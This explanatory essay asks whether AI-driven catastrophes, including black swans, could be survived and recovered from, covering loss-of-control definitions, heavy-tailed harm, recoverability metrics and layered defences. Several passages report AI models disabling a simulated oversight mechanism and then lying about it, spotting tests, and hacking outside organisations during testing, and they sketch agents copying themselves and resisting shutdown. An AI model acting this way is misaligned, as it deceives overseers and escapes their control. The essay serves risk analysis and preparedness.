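# Whether Catastrophic Surprises From AI Can Be Survived and Recovered From

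## The AI transition and where it stands

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from assisting people to doing most intellectual work, including the research that produces better AI. It could bring large gains in medicine, science and living standards, but also disasters. Some of these disasters may be "black swans", events of extreme impact that the people affected did not expect. Researchers have begun to ask whether humanity could survive such an event and recover from it.

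In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade or less. Societies would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons or autocrats' use of AI.

### Models and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes in text, images or other data and produces answers, pictures or code. Engineers build a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined in layers, and train it on enormous numbers of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. The first stage of training gives the model broad knowledge, and later stages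 reward it for the kinds of answers its developers want.

A model learns its skills and habits in training, so even its developers often cannot explain its behaviour or predict how it will fail, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report covers research published before December 2025 and draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

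An agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it pursue a task by itself over many steps. The tools might include a web browser, a memory and a way to run code. A person can delete a foolish email that a chatbot has drafted, but an agent may send one before anyone reads it.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Many of their developers keep the weights private and sell access, so they can monitor use and withdraw a model. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can run copies. These open-weight models are valuable to researchers and to firms with little money, but nobody can recall one after its release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Developers can also copy abilities from private models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced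 highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

### What AI can do in late 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts thought AI could not perform, including solving mathematical problems that need novel insight and independently carrying out projects that take several days. AI has since done the first and is getting closer to doing the second.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’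 greatest challenge*, which also reports that mathematicians have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems with AI since September.

It is less clear how far this ability extends. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that it is mostly limited to abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Even an ability this uneven would matter for the transition, because improving AI models' capabilities is largely a matter of mathematics and code.

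AI already does part of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that AI systems are driving research progress inside the company and describes its aim to build an automated AI researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that this is a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI's staff use agents, often several at a time, to write code and run experiments, and the company hopes to have the automated researcher by March 2028. People still direct the work, so the transition is under way but incomplete.

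Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time as the company's account of this acceleration. Pachocki warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and he called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

### Misalignment

A misaligned system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. This can happen because developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without becoming more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Another group trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and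 went to the old spot.

More capable models have produced more worrying results in the laboratory. When researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous tendency could go unnoticed until a model is deployed.

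Researchers disagree about what such findings mean for future models. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes present misalignment as "bounded". A model that fails at a task still does something related to it. It may satisfy the letter of the instructions or break a common-sense rule in order to finish, but it generally does not pretend to work while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. If that is correct, developers can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude. Barak does not rule out that hidden aims will emerge in stronger models, and he thinks even bounded misalignment could do extreme harm in high-stakes settings, including AI research.

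### Four kinds of disaster

In cases of misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by engineering a pathogen that starts a pandemic or by attacking the software that runs a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* describes an actual attack, in which hackers used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic thought the hackers were very likely sponsored by the Chinese state.

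AI systems could also act outside human control. A misaligned agent might copy itself to other computers, conceal its actions and obstruct attempts to shut it down. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its system had broken into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. However, people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases, according to The Korea Times.

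Many interacting AI systems can cause accidents without any hostile aim. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the example of automated systems that compete for resources and exhaust a region's energy or a market's cash before anyone can intervene. Agents built on the same model may also fail in the same way at the same time, although the 2026 safety report found only limited evidence of such failures outside the laboratory.

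The remaining danger is a gradual transfer of decisions to AI. People hand over one task after another, each time for a good reason, until they no longer have the skills to do without the systems or cannot agree to switch them off. There is a small early sign of this in medicine, where one study found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6 per cent three months after they began to work with AI support.

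These dangers can overlap, and other lists divide them differently. Barak's essay on Windows on Theory treats the concentration of power in a few human hands and a worldwide shift towards authoritarian states as separate dangers. Barak guesses that if the transition goes badly, the most likely cause will be a "hot mess", an accumulation of many troubles with no single event to blame. That would make recovery harder to plan, since emergency plans usually begin with a recognisable event.

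### What counts as loss of control

By Bengio and colleagues' definition, loss of control has occurred when nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and getting them back under control would be "extremely costly or impossible". An agent breaking into another company's servers would not count as loss of control under this definition if its developer could still switch it off at modest cost.

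Loss of control would require three things. AI systems would need certain abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would need a tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions, whether through misalignment or because somebody instructed them to. And people would have to deploy them where they could reach something important, such as cloud computing or an energy grid. The report concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. That conclusion is based on evidence from before December 2025, so it predates the July intrusions and the year's advances in mathematics and research.

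The definition covers two cases, and Gruetzemacher bases a scheme of emergency planning on the difference between them. Where regaining control is extremely costly, people can still do it, and they need a plan for stopping the system, removing the threat and restoring what broke. In the gravest cases, that plan might involve shutting down electricity supplies on which lives depend. Where regaining control is impossible, no plan for the emergency itself will help, so all the useful work has to come earlier. Gruetzemacher would have engineers rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around, for example by giving human operators a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure quickly. Enough preparation of this kind could turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one.

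"Impossible" can cover outcomes short of extinction. Gruetzemacher expects these outcomes to last indefinitely and to range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. A permanent loss of humanity's power to steer its own future counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. The safety report's summary and glossary use a looser phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", which could also cover cases where a path exists but nobody can see it at first.

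Researchers also disagree somewhat about scope. Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to cases in which AI systems actively undermine control, and class over-reliance on AI separately as "passive" loss of control. Gruetzemacher includes over-reliance as a form of accidental loss. The wider definition is more useful for judging recovery, because a society that can no longer run its infrastructure without AI may suffer just as much in taking back control even if no system resists.

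### Learning from failure

Societies have made most technologies safe by learning from failures. Engineers studied burst boilers and crashed aircraft, and people always survived to improve the next design. People disagree on whether this will work for AI, largely because they disagree on whether small failures will come before large ones. Barak, on Windows on Theory, expects some warning signs if AI is on a path towards seizing control, and considers the story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* less realistic. In that story, an AI manipulates its own training, smuggles out copies of itself and releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power to search for a cure. If the first failure were of that sort, nobody would be left to learn from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against waiting for certainty because a society that waits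 until rapid AI-driven progress is beyond doubt will have no time left to prepare for it. But governments that act before the evidence is in may entrench measures that do not work. The Korea Times notes that experts have reached no consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is or how soon one might come, so governments cannot settle the matter by consulting them.

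## What makes an event a surprise

Learning from small failures protects people only against large failures that resemble them. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, used the term "black swan" to describe large failures that don't resemble earlier ones. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), he says such an event has three features. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. The name refers to Europeans' belief that all swans were white, which millions of sightings had confirmed before travellers saw black ones in Australia.

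The third mark makes it hard to judge afterwards whether an event was a black swan. Someone will usually have written a warning, and it stands out once people have forgotten the false alarms around it. What people expected beforehand is better evidence than a warning singled out later.

Whether an event is a surprise also depends on whose expectations it violates. Taleb considers it a severe mistake to look for an "objective" black swan, one that would be a black swan for every observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Similarly, a developer whose system has already broken into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, has less reason to be surprised by a larger break-out than a hospital whose network goes down as a result.

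Expecting an attack can prevent it or change the form it takes. Taleb argues that if the September 11 attacks had seemed conceivable the day before, airlines would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened. He concedes that something else might have happened instead, since an enemy who knows what the defenders know can pick another route. Natural hazards don't adapt to defences in this way; nobody could have stopped the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but a warning system would have reduced the damage. AI could lead to both accidents, which warnings make less harmful, and deliberate attacks by people or misaligned agents, which may get around the defences that warnings prompt.

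### Grey swans, normal accidents and black balls

Some disasters are rare but foreseeable. In *Could a 'grey swan' event bring down the AI revolution?*, Shackell uses "grey swan" for an event that people know could have a massive impact but do not deal with adequately. Writers often disagree about which label fits an event. The legal scholar Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, counts the COVID-19 pandemic as a black swan, whereas Taleb has said it was not one, because a global pandemic was certain to come eventually.

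The sociologist Charles Perrow described another source of surprise in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some systems, such as nuclear power stations, parts interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. At the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare. An engineer can expect some accident without being able to predict which one, and extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding interactions. Gruetzemacher's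 example of automated systems that exhaust a region's energy fits this description well.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. "By default" means in a world roughly like today's, where states cannot watch everyone closely, no authority can reliably settle conflicts between states, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Everyone might see the danger at once and cities would still be destroyed, so a black ball's effects need not be a surprise.

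AI might turn existing knowledge into something like a black ball. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses the argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. An AI model with expert knowledge could give the skill to people who already want to use one, and if the model were open-weight, nobody could take the skill back.

### Heavy tails

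The size of a disaster can be as surprising as its kind. Harm is heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for most of the total. Suppose that AI systems cause 1,000 incidents, of which 900 cost $1 million each, 90 cost $10 million each, and nine cost $100 million each. Together these 999 incidents cost $2.7 billion. The last one costs $10 billion, almost four times as much as the others combined. By contrast, the tallest person in a crowd of 1,000 adds almost nothing to the crowd's total height.

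Experience is a poor guide to such harm. An insurer who had seen only the 999 smaller incidents would estimate the average cost at about $2.7 million, but the average over all 1,000 is $12.7 million. A longer record would not necessarily help. If each incident has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a giant one, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 incidents will include none. Carpenter and colleagues use Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

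### Sudden abilities and mistaken perceptions

Kolt argues that large harms from AI are hard to predict because progress in AI is hard to predict. One model failed completely at a set of logic and mathematics questions, then answered them almost perfectly after a single change, longer training. Developers may also miss abilities that a model already has, because they observe only what they test. Much of the danger comes from how a model interacts with institutions, which no test of the model alone can reveal. Kolt adds that policymakers tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or that they cannot quantify.

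Several of Kolt's examples are not black swans in Taleb's strict sense. Hackers might exploit a flaw in AI systems that control aviation, or somebody might use a drug-discovery tool to design chemical weapons. Once a law review has described these possibilities, they are closer to grey swans. Most of Kolt's proposals would help in either case. Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, use varied measures that are unlikely to fail together, choose rules that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new kinds of regulation, and give more weight to the worst outcomes. For example, a regulator could pay people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems, then plant a few flaws to see whether anyone reports them.

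All this assumes that surprises come from a world that changes faster than people can follow. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that a black swan can also occur in a world that does not change, because people misjudge it. They start from a standard mathematical model of decision-making, in which each action in a given situation has some value and leads to further situations with certain probabilities. They then compare the true model with a distorted one that stands for human perception. In their definition, a situation and an action together form a black swan if two conditions hold:

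- The true loss is much worse than the perceived loss. If *r* is the true value, a negative number, and *u(r)* the value people perceive, then *r* − *u(r)* < −*C*, where *C* is a large positive number.
- The true probability *p* is small but real, 0 < *p* < *ε* for some small *ε*, while people perceive it as zero.

A manager meets both conditions if they believe a failure would cost $1 million and could never happen, when in fact it would cost $1 billion and happens once in 1,000 years.

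Lee and colleagues prove that more data does not remove the error. As observations accumulate, people's estimates settle on the value of the world as they perceive it, which differs from the true value by more than a fixed minimum for as long as the distortion lasts. Similarly, a thousand weighings on a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too low give a precise but wrong answer. The damage also depends on how complex the decision is. In the simplest cases they analyse, such as a choice with only one step, the distorted model still leads to the right action, but with three possible situations and two steps it can lead to the wrong one.

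Their real-life examples are uneven. They cite the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, arguing that only investors' perception of the firm changed in its last 72 hours. But a bank depends on its investors' confidence, so a change in their perception is a change in the world. The death of Victor Prather is a better example. In May 1961, Prather rose to 113,720 feet in a balloon to test a space suit, and the suit worked. After landing in the ocean, he opened the faceplate to breathe fresh air, slipped into the water during the rescue, and drowned when the suit filled. Nothing about suits or water had changed, and the planners had treated the faceplate as a minor detail.

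The distinction also depends on the period considered. Lee and colleagues show that any black swan counts as their static kind over a short enough interval, and during the AI transition such intervals may be very short. Their argument still suggests an easy precaution. Before trying to forecast new technology, a company or government can check which failures it treats as impossible and whether it has any evidence that they are.

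### A disaster announced in advance

Axios reported on October 9, 2026, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months, roughly between April and October 2027. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

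If the event comes, few people in the industry should be surprised by its type. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. They do not specify the cause, which might be a swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal tests or somebody finding an unexpected way to misuse an already available model. The date is known only loosely. With a window of half a year, a hospital has reason to check its generators but cannot know when to call in extra staff.

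People in the field disagree sharply about how large a surprise from AI could be. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". Even the damage Amodei describes would be far smaller than a civilisation-scale disaster, such as the death of a tenth of humanity.

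How far the harm will spread is perhaps the least certain part. An attack on one bank's computers may disrupt only its customers, for a short time, but an attack that stops electricity may also stop water pumps, telephones and the machines that engineers need for repairs. Perrow's work suggests that people are unlikely to trace all such connections beforehand. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a taxonomy of AI risks with separate categories for harms that are "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected". Insiders could be right about the cyberattack, yet its harm could be both bigger and worse than they expected.

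An event that has been predicted can still surprise some people. A large cyberattack in 2027 would be a grey swan for the insiders, but might be a black swan for people who had never heard of the danger. The forecast deserves only moderate weight, because Curi does not give the number of insiders or any probabilities, and "a major event" could describe many outcomes. A year without such an attack would not show that the insiders were wrong to worry, since somebody might have prevented it.

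The companies' preparations would do little to reduce the surprise for everyone else. Curi reports that their planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. That may lead to better laws, but it will not protect basic services such as the water supply.

### More scenarios or more general capacities

One response is to imagine more disasters in more detail. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They want people to imagine more of the last group before those events happen. Their model is a US government exercise in which insurers estimate the losses from a car bomb in Atlanta. The exercise specifies the street corner, the wind, 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. Insurers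 could hardly put a price on an event described only as "a cyberattack on finance or power".

For AI, one team would write a scenario of this kind, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The separation matters because people who invent a vivid disaster may overestimate its likelihood. The team would then publish the result, combine it with evidence from real events, and start again with another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues expect the procedure to correct both excessive fear and complacency, since a detailed story makes implausible steps easier to spot.

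The team cannot know how many scenarios it has missed, however many it writes, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that deep ambiguity would persist. Their mathematical model also assumes that nobody forgets a recorded scenario, which is optimistic about institutions. Estimates also go out of date. A 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND found that language models gave little help to teams planning a biological attack, but by 2025 several developers could not say the same of their new models. Published scenarios may even inform attackers. Taleb objects that people learn too precisely. After the First World War, France fortified the route of the previous German invasion, and in 1940 the German army went around the fortifications.

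Taleb would rather make societies robust to errors than improve their predictions. That means building capacities that help in many kinds of emergency, such as spare equipment, trained response teams and ways to run essential services by hand. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the research institute LawAI, makes a related argument for great efforts to keep options open if transformative AI is possible. Kolt takes from the writer David Collingridge the problem that a technology is easy to control while its harms are unknown, but has become hard to control by the time they are known. General capacities ease this problem because a government can train a response team without knowing which harm will come.

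No single capacity helps in every catastrophe. Stored food does not stop a pathogen, and backup computers don't help if they run the same faulty software as the originals. General preparation is also hard to justify in a budget. Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to lock their cockpit doors just before September 11. This prevents the attacks, so the public sees only the expense and may vote the legislator out.

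There is also no obvious point at which to stop spending. For cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, Kolt draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Lee and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case becomes impractical once it includes black swans. An investor who assumed that every bank might fail, for example, would hardly invest at all. Applying the rule strictly to AI could also prohibit tools that would make society safer, and Kolt accepts that heavy restrictions might do this.

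The two approaches work better together. Planners could write 20 very different scenarios, involving escaped agents, pathogens and market crashes, and pay first for whatever most of them require. A way for officials to communicate without the internet would probably be one of the first purchases. If a disaster then occurred that none of the scenarios covered, people would be more likely to already have something useful, provided enough of them were alive and free to use it.

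## What it means for a catastrophe to be recoverable

Being alive after a disaster and being free to act are separate conditions, and AI could take away either one. Ordinary words such as "survive" and "recover" blur the difference, so it is worth separating four properties of a catastrophe:

- It is *survivable* if some people remain alive.
- It is *reversible* if the old state of affairs can return.
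- It is *recoverable* if people can regain both a working civilisation and control over its direction, whether or not the new civilisation resembles the old one.
- It is *compensable* if somebody can make up for the losses with money, or with something else that the victims would accept in exchange.

A catastrophe can be recoverable even if its harm can't be reversed. A bank that loses its records can often restore them from a backup and compensate its customers for the wait, but few catastrophes would be like that. If an engineered pathogen killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, nothing would bring them back or compensate them. The catastrophe would still be recoverable if the survivors had power stations, courts and schools, and could go on debating how to run the world.

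People can also be generously compensated for a catastrophe and never recover from it. Suppose AI systems took over every government and paid each citizen a large income. Nobody would be poorer, but no election or protest could ever remove the systems. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives death and life imprisonment as examples of "terminal" outcomes for one person. A prisoner serving a life sentence has survived, and may even eat well, but will never again decide how to live.

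Speed alone is a poor measure of recovery. Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by whether it preserves humanity's strategic options and the continuity of its governments. A country might restore its electricity within a week by handing the grid to an AI system that nobody could later replace. Having human engineers repair the grid more slowly could be better.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

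A catastrophe that rules out recovery is an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Humanity could die out, or it could survive but never reach "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible level. It could also reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good condition and later ruin its prospects.

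Bostrom uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why permanence matters so much. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though most people think the opposite. About 80 million people would survive the smaller war today, and their descendants could have most of human history ahead of them, since Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

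Parfit's ranking depends on how much one values people who do not yet exist. Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that some theories of population ethics may not treat early extinction as enormously bad. The distinction is still useful to someone who holds such a theory, because 80 million survivors can correct mistakes and care for one another.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) treats existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which happens when humanity becomes locked into a bad set of futures. The result could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but has little or no value.

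For AI in particular, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may remain, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent human disempowerment:** people have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way to regain it. They may still be numerous and rich.

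The endpoints can overlap, but each needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could wreck the world's institutions does not show that it could also kill people in remote places who hardly depend on those institutions. A long collapse also does not prove that nobody will ever rebuild. Bostrom similarly argues that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would stop the survivors.

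### Hard cases

AI systems could run the world well, keeping everyone healthy and prosperous, while nobody could change the systems' aims. Sienicki and Sienicki would count this as permanent disempowerment if the loss of influence were extensive enough to curtail humanity's future. It fits Ord's description of a dystopia less easily, because the inhabitants' lives may be good. Whether Bostrom would count it as a catastrophe would depend on what the systems went on to do, because his definition concerns the potential for desirable development and includes any intelligent life that originates on Earth. Greaves also argues that if other intelligent, sentient beings replaced humans, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

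The disagreement is about whether human control matters in itself or only for its results. Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to value control, because without it nobody could correct the systems if their aims turned out to be slightly wrong or circumstances changed. People could survive in a world like this, and perhaps live pleasantly, but they would not have recovered control over its direction.

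*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more exactly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The prosperous people in the example can achieve many small goals but cannot set the large ones. Survivors of a collapse can set whatever goals they like but lack the means to achieve most of them. A full recovery would restore both the ability to set goals and the ability to achieve them.

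Control also exists at different levels. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has given up little if the council can replace the system next year. Chin and colleagues point out that control belongs to somebody in particular, so one group can have it while another has lost it. If a dictator used AI to rule the world permanently, one human would have control, but nearly everyone else would have lost it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not settle how widely people must share influence for humanity to count as having control, though one person's control is surely not enough.

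If civilisation collapsed and people rebuilt it only after 10,000 years, the loss would not be permanent, so the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe on any of these definitions. The interruption would take up a thousandth of one per cent of a billion habitable years, but about 400 generations would live and die before it ended. "Recoverable" is therefore a low standard, and a planner who wants to help people now alive should also estimate the chance of meeting a deadline, such as restoring food supplies, electricity and self-government within ten years. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend reporting a missed deadline without treating it as proof that recovery is impossible.

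Survivors might also build a comfortable society in which each generation decides not to redevelop advanced technology. Under Bostrom's classification, this would be permanent stagnation, because the society would never reach technological maturity. But if recovery means having a working civilisation and control over its direction, the society would have recovered, as long as each new generation was free to choose differently.

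People living through a catastrophe may not know which of these cases they are in. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship, established with the help of AI, that looks permanent. If "existential catastrophe" means an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, nobody can be sure the takeover is one, because the regime might fall after a few years. Oddly, this definition could also count helping somebody across the road as an existential catastrophe if, through a long chain of accidents, it led to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

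Greaves instead proposes judging an event by how much it lowers the expected value of the future. This suits planners better because they have to act before they know the outcome. It also means that a verdict of "existential catastrophe" could be mistaken, so survivors would have reason to keep trying even when their prospects looked hopeless.

### Recoverability as a probability

Sienicki and Sienicki express recoverability as a conditional probability, which can be shortened to *Q*. Let *C* be a particular AI catastrophe, and let *E* be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three existential endpoints. Then

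*Q* = P(not *E*, given *C*).

If *Q* is 80 per cent, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding all three of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment after the catastrophe strikes. A forecaster cannot simply multiply the chances of avoiding each, because these outcomes may not be independent. Leaving extinction aside, suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of leading to irreversible collapse and a 10 per cent chance of leading to permanent disempowerment. *Q* is then 90 per cent if the two always occur together and 80 per cent if they never do.

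Total existential risk has two parts:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

The last term covers futures in which humanity reaches an endpoint without the catastrophe, for instance by gradually handing its decisions over to AI. *Q* contains no information about those futures.

Governments should not try to make *Q* as high as possible, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and assume for now that humanity reaches an endpoint only through a catastrophe. A catastrophe occurs in 100 of these futures. It is recoverable in 80 of the 100, so *Q* is 80 per cent, and unrecoverable in 20 of the 1,000, so existential risk is 2 per cent.

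A prevention programme then stops 40 of the recoverable catastrophes and five of the unrecoverable ones. Of the 55 that remain, 40 are recoverable, so *Q* has fallen to 40 ÷ 55, or about 73 per cent. Existential risk has also fallen, to 1.5 per cent, but a government that judged the programme by *Q* would call it a failure. Something like this could easily happen in practice, because the disasters that are easiest to prevent may also be the easiest to recover from.

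The table compares this programme with two other policies. One prevents no catastrophes but makes society resilient enough to recover from five that would otherwise have been unrecoverable. The other is careless and adds 100 recoverable catastrophes and five unrecoverable ones.

| Policy | Recoverable | Unrecoverable | *Q* | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 20 | 80% | 2.0% |
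| Prevention | 40 | 15 | 73% | 1.5% |
| Resilience | 85 | 15 | 85% | 1.5% |
| Carelessness | 180 | 25 | 88% | 2.5% |

The careless policy is the worst of the four, even though it has the highest *Q*. Prevention and resilience reduce existential risk equally, but prevention also avoids 45 catastrophes, each of which might kill hundreds of millions of people. If humanity also lost control gradually, without a catastrophe, in another ten futures, existential risk would be one percentage point higher in every row, but *Q* would not change.

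*Q* is still useful for deciding what to prepare, because it directs attention to what people would need once a catastrophe had begun. Anyone who uses it to measure success also has to report the number of catastrophes and the total existential risk.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) describes three layers of protection. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin, response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. For a misaligned agent, prevention might mean testing it before release, response might mean disconnecting the computers it runs on, and resilience might mean storing food in case the disconnection stops deliveries.

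The probability that a particular risk causes extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, *g* is the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* is the probability that it then gets past resilience. If Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' "global catastrophe" is the catastrophe *C*, then *c* × *g* corresponds to P(*C*) and *e* to 1 − *Q*. The match is incomplete, because *e* covers only extinction and *Q* also takes in collapse and disempowerment.

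If *c* is 20 per cent, *g* is 10 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent, the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent. Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to work out which number they can halve the most times with the money they have. The size of a cut in percentage points is a misleading guide to how much it lowers the risk. Cutting *c* by four points, from 20 to 16 per cent, lowers the risk by a fifth, but cutting *e* by four points, from 5 to 1 per cent, lowers it by four-fifths.

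Sometimes one layer is hardly worth funding. For example, people have little chance of keeping the damage local after a large asteroid strikes, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. In most other cases, each layer has some chance of working and becomes more expensive to improve as the cheap measures run out, so a large enough budget should fund all three layers.

### When the layers fail together

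The formula remains correct when the layers depend on one another, but only if *g* and *e* are conditional. It is easy to get this wrong by measuring each layer separately. Suppose each of the three fails in 10 per cent of emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one emergency in 1,000.

Now suppose that half of each layer's failures have a common cause, perhaps a faulty AI model that companies use to watch for intruders, officials use to coordinate emergency services and shops use to distribute food. All three layers then fail together in at least 5 per cent of emergencies, 50 times as often as if they failed independently. Testing the layers one at a time would still show a failure rate of 10 per cent for each. But a failure of prevention is now a sign that the other layers are failing too. The second layer fails in about 53 per cent of the emergencies where prevention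 fails, and the third fails in about 95 per cent of those where the first two fail.

In this example, halving the unrelated failures would leave the risk at about 5 per cent, while removing the common cause would reduce it to about one in 7,000. So adding a second, independent way of distributing food can reduce the risk more than making the existing way more reliable.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between the layers out of their calculation, but they describe several. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment. A plan for a power cut is useless if it exists only on computers. A terrorist attack at one airport contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft at another. Planes diverted after the attack crowded the second airport's taxiways, so aircraft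 had to taxi on the runway that others were using for take-off. The attack had thus removed a protection at an airport where nobody was looking for its effects.

A catastrophe can weaken society's defences against the next one. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. Even a regional war that doesn't directly threaten humanity can be dangerous, because it can make governments less willing to cooperate against other threats.

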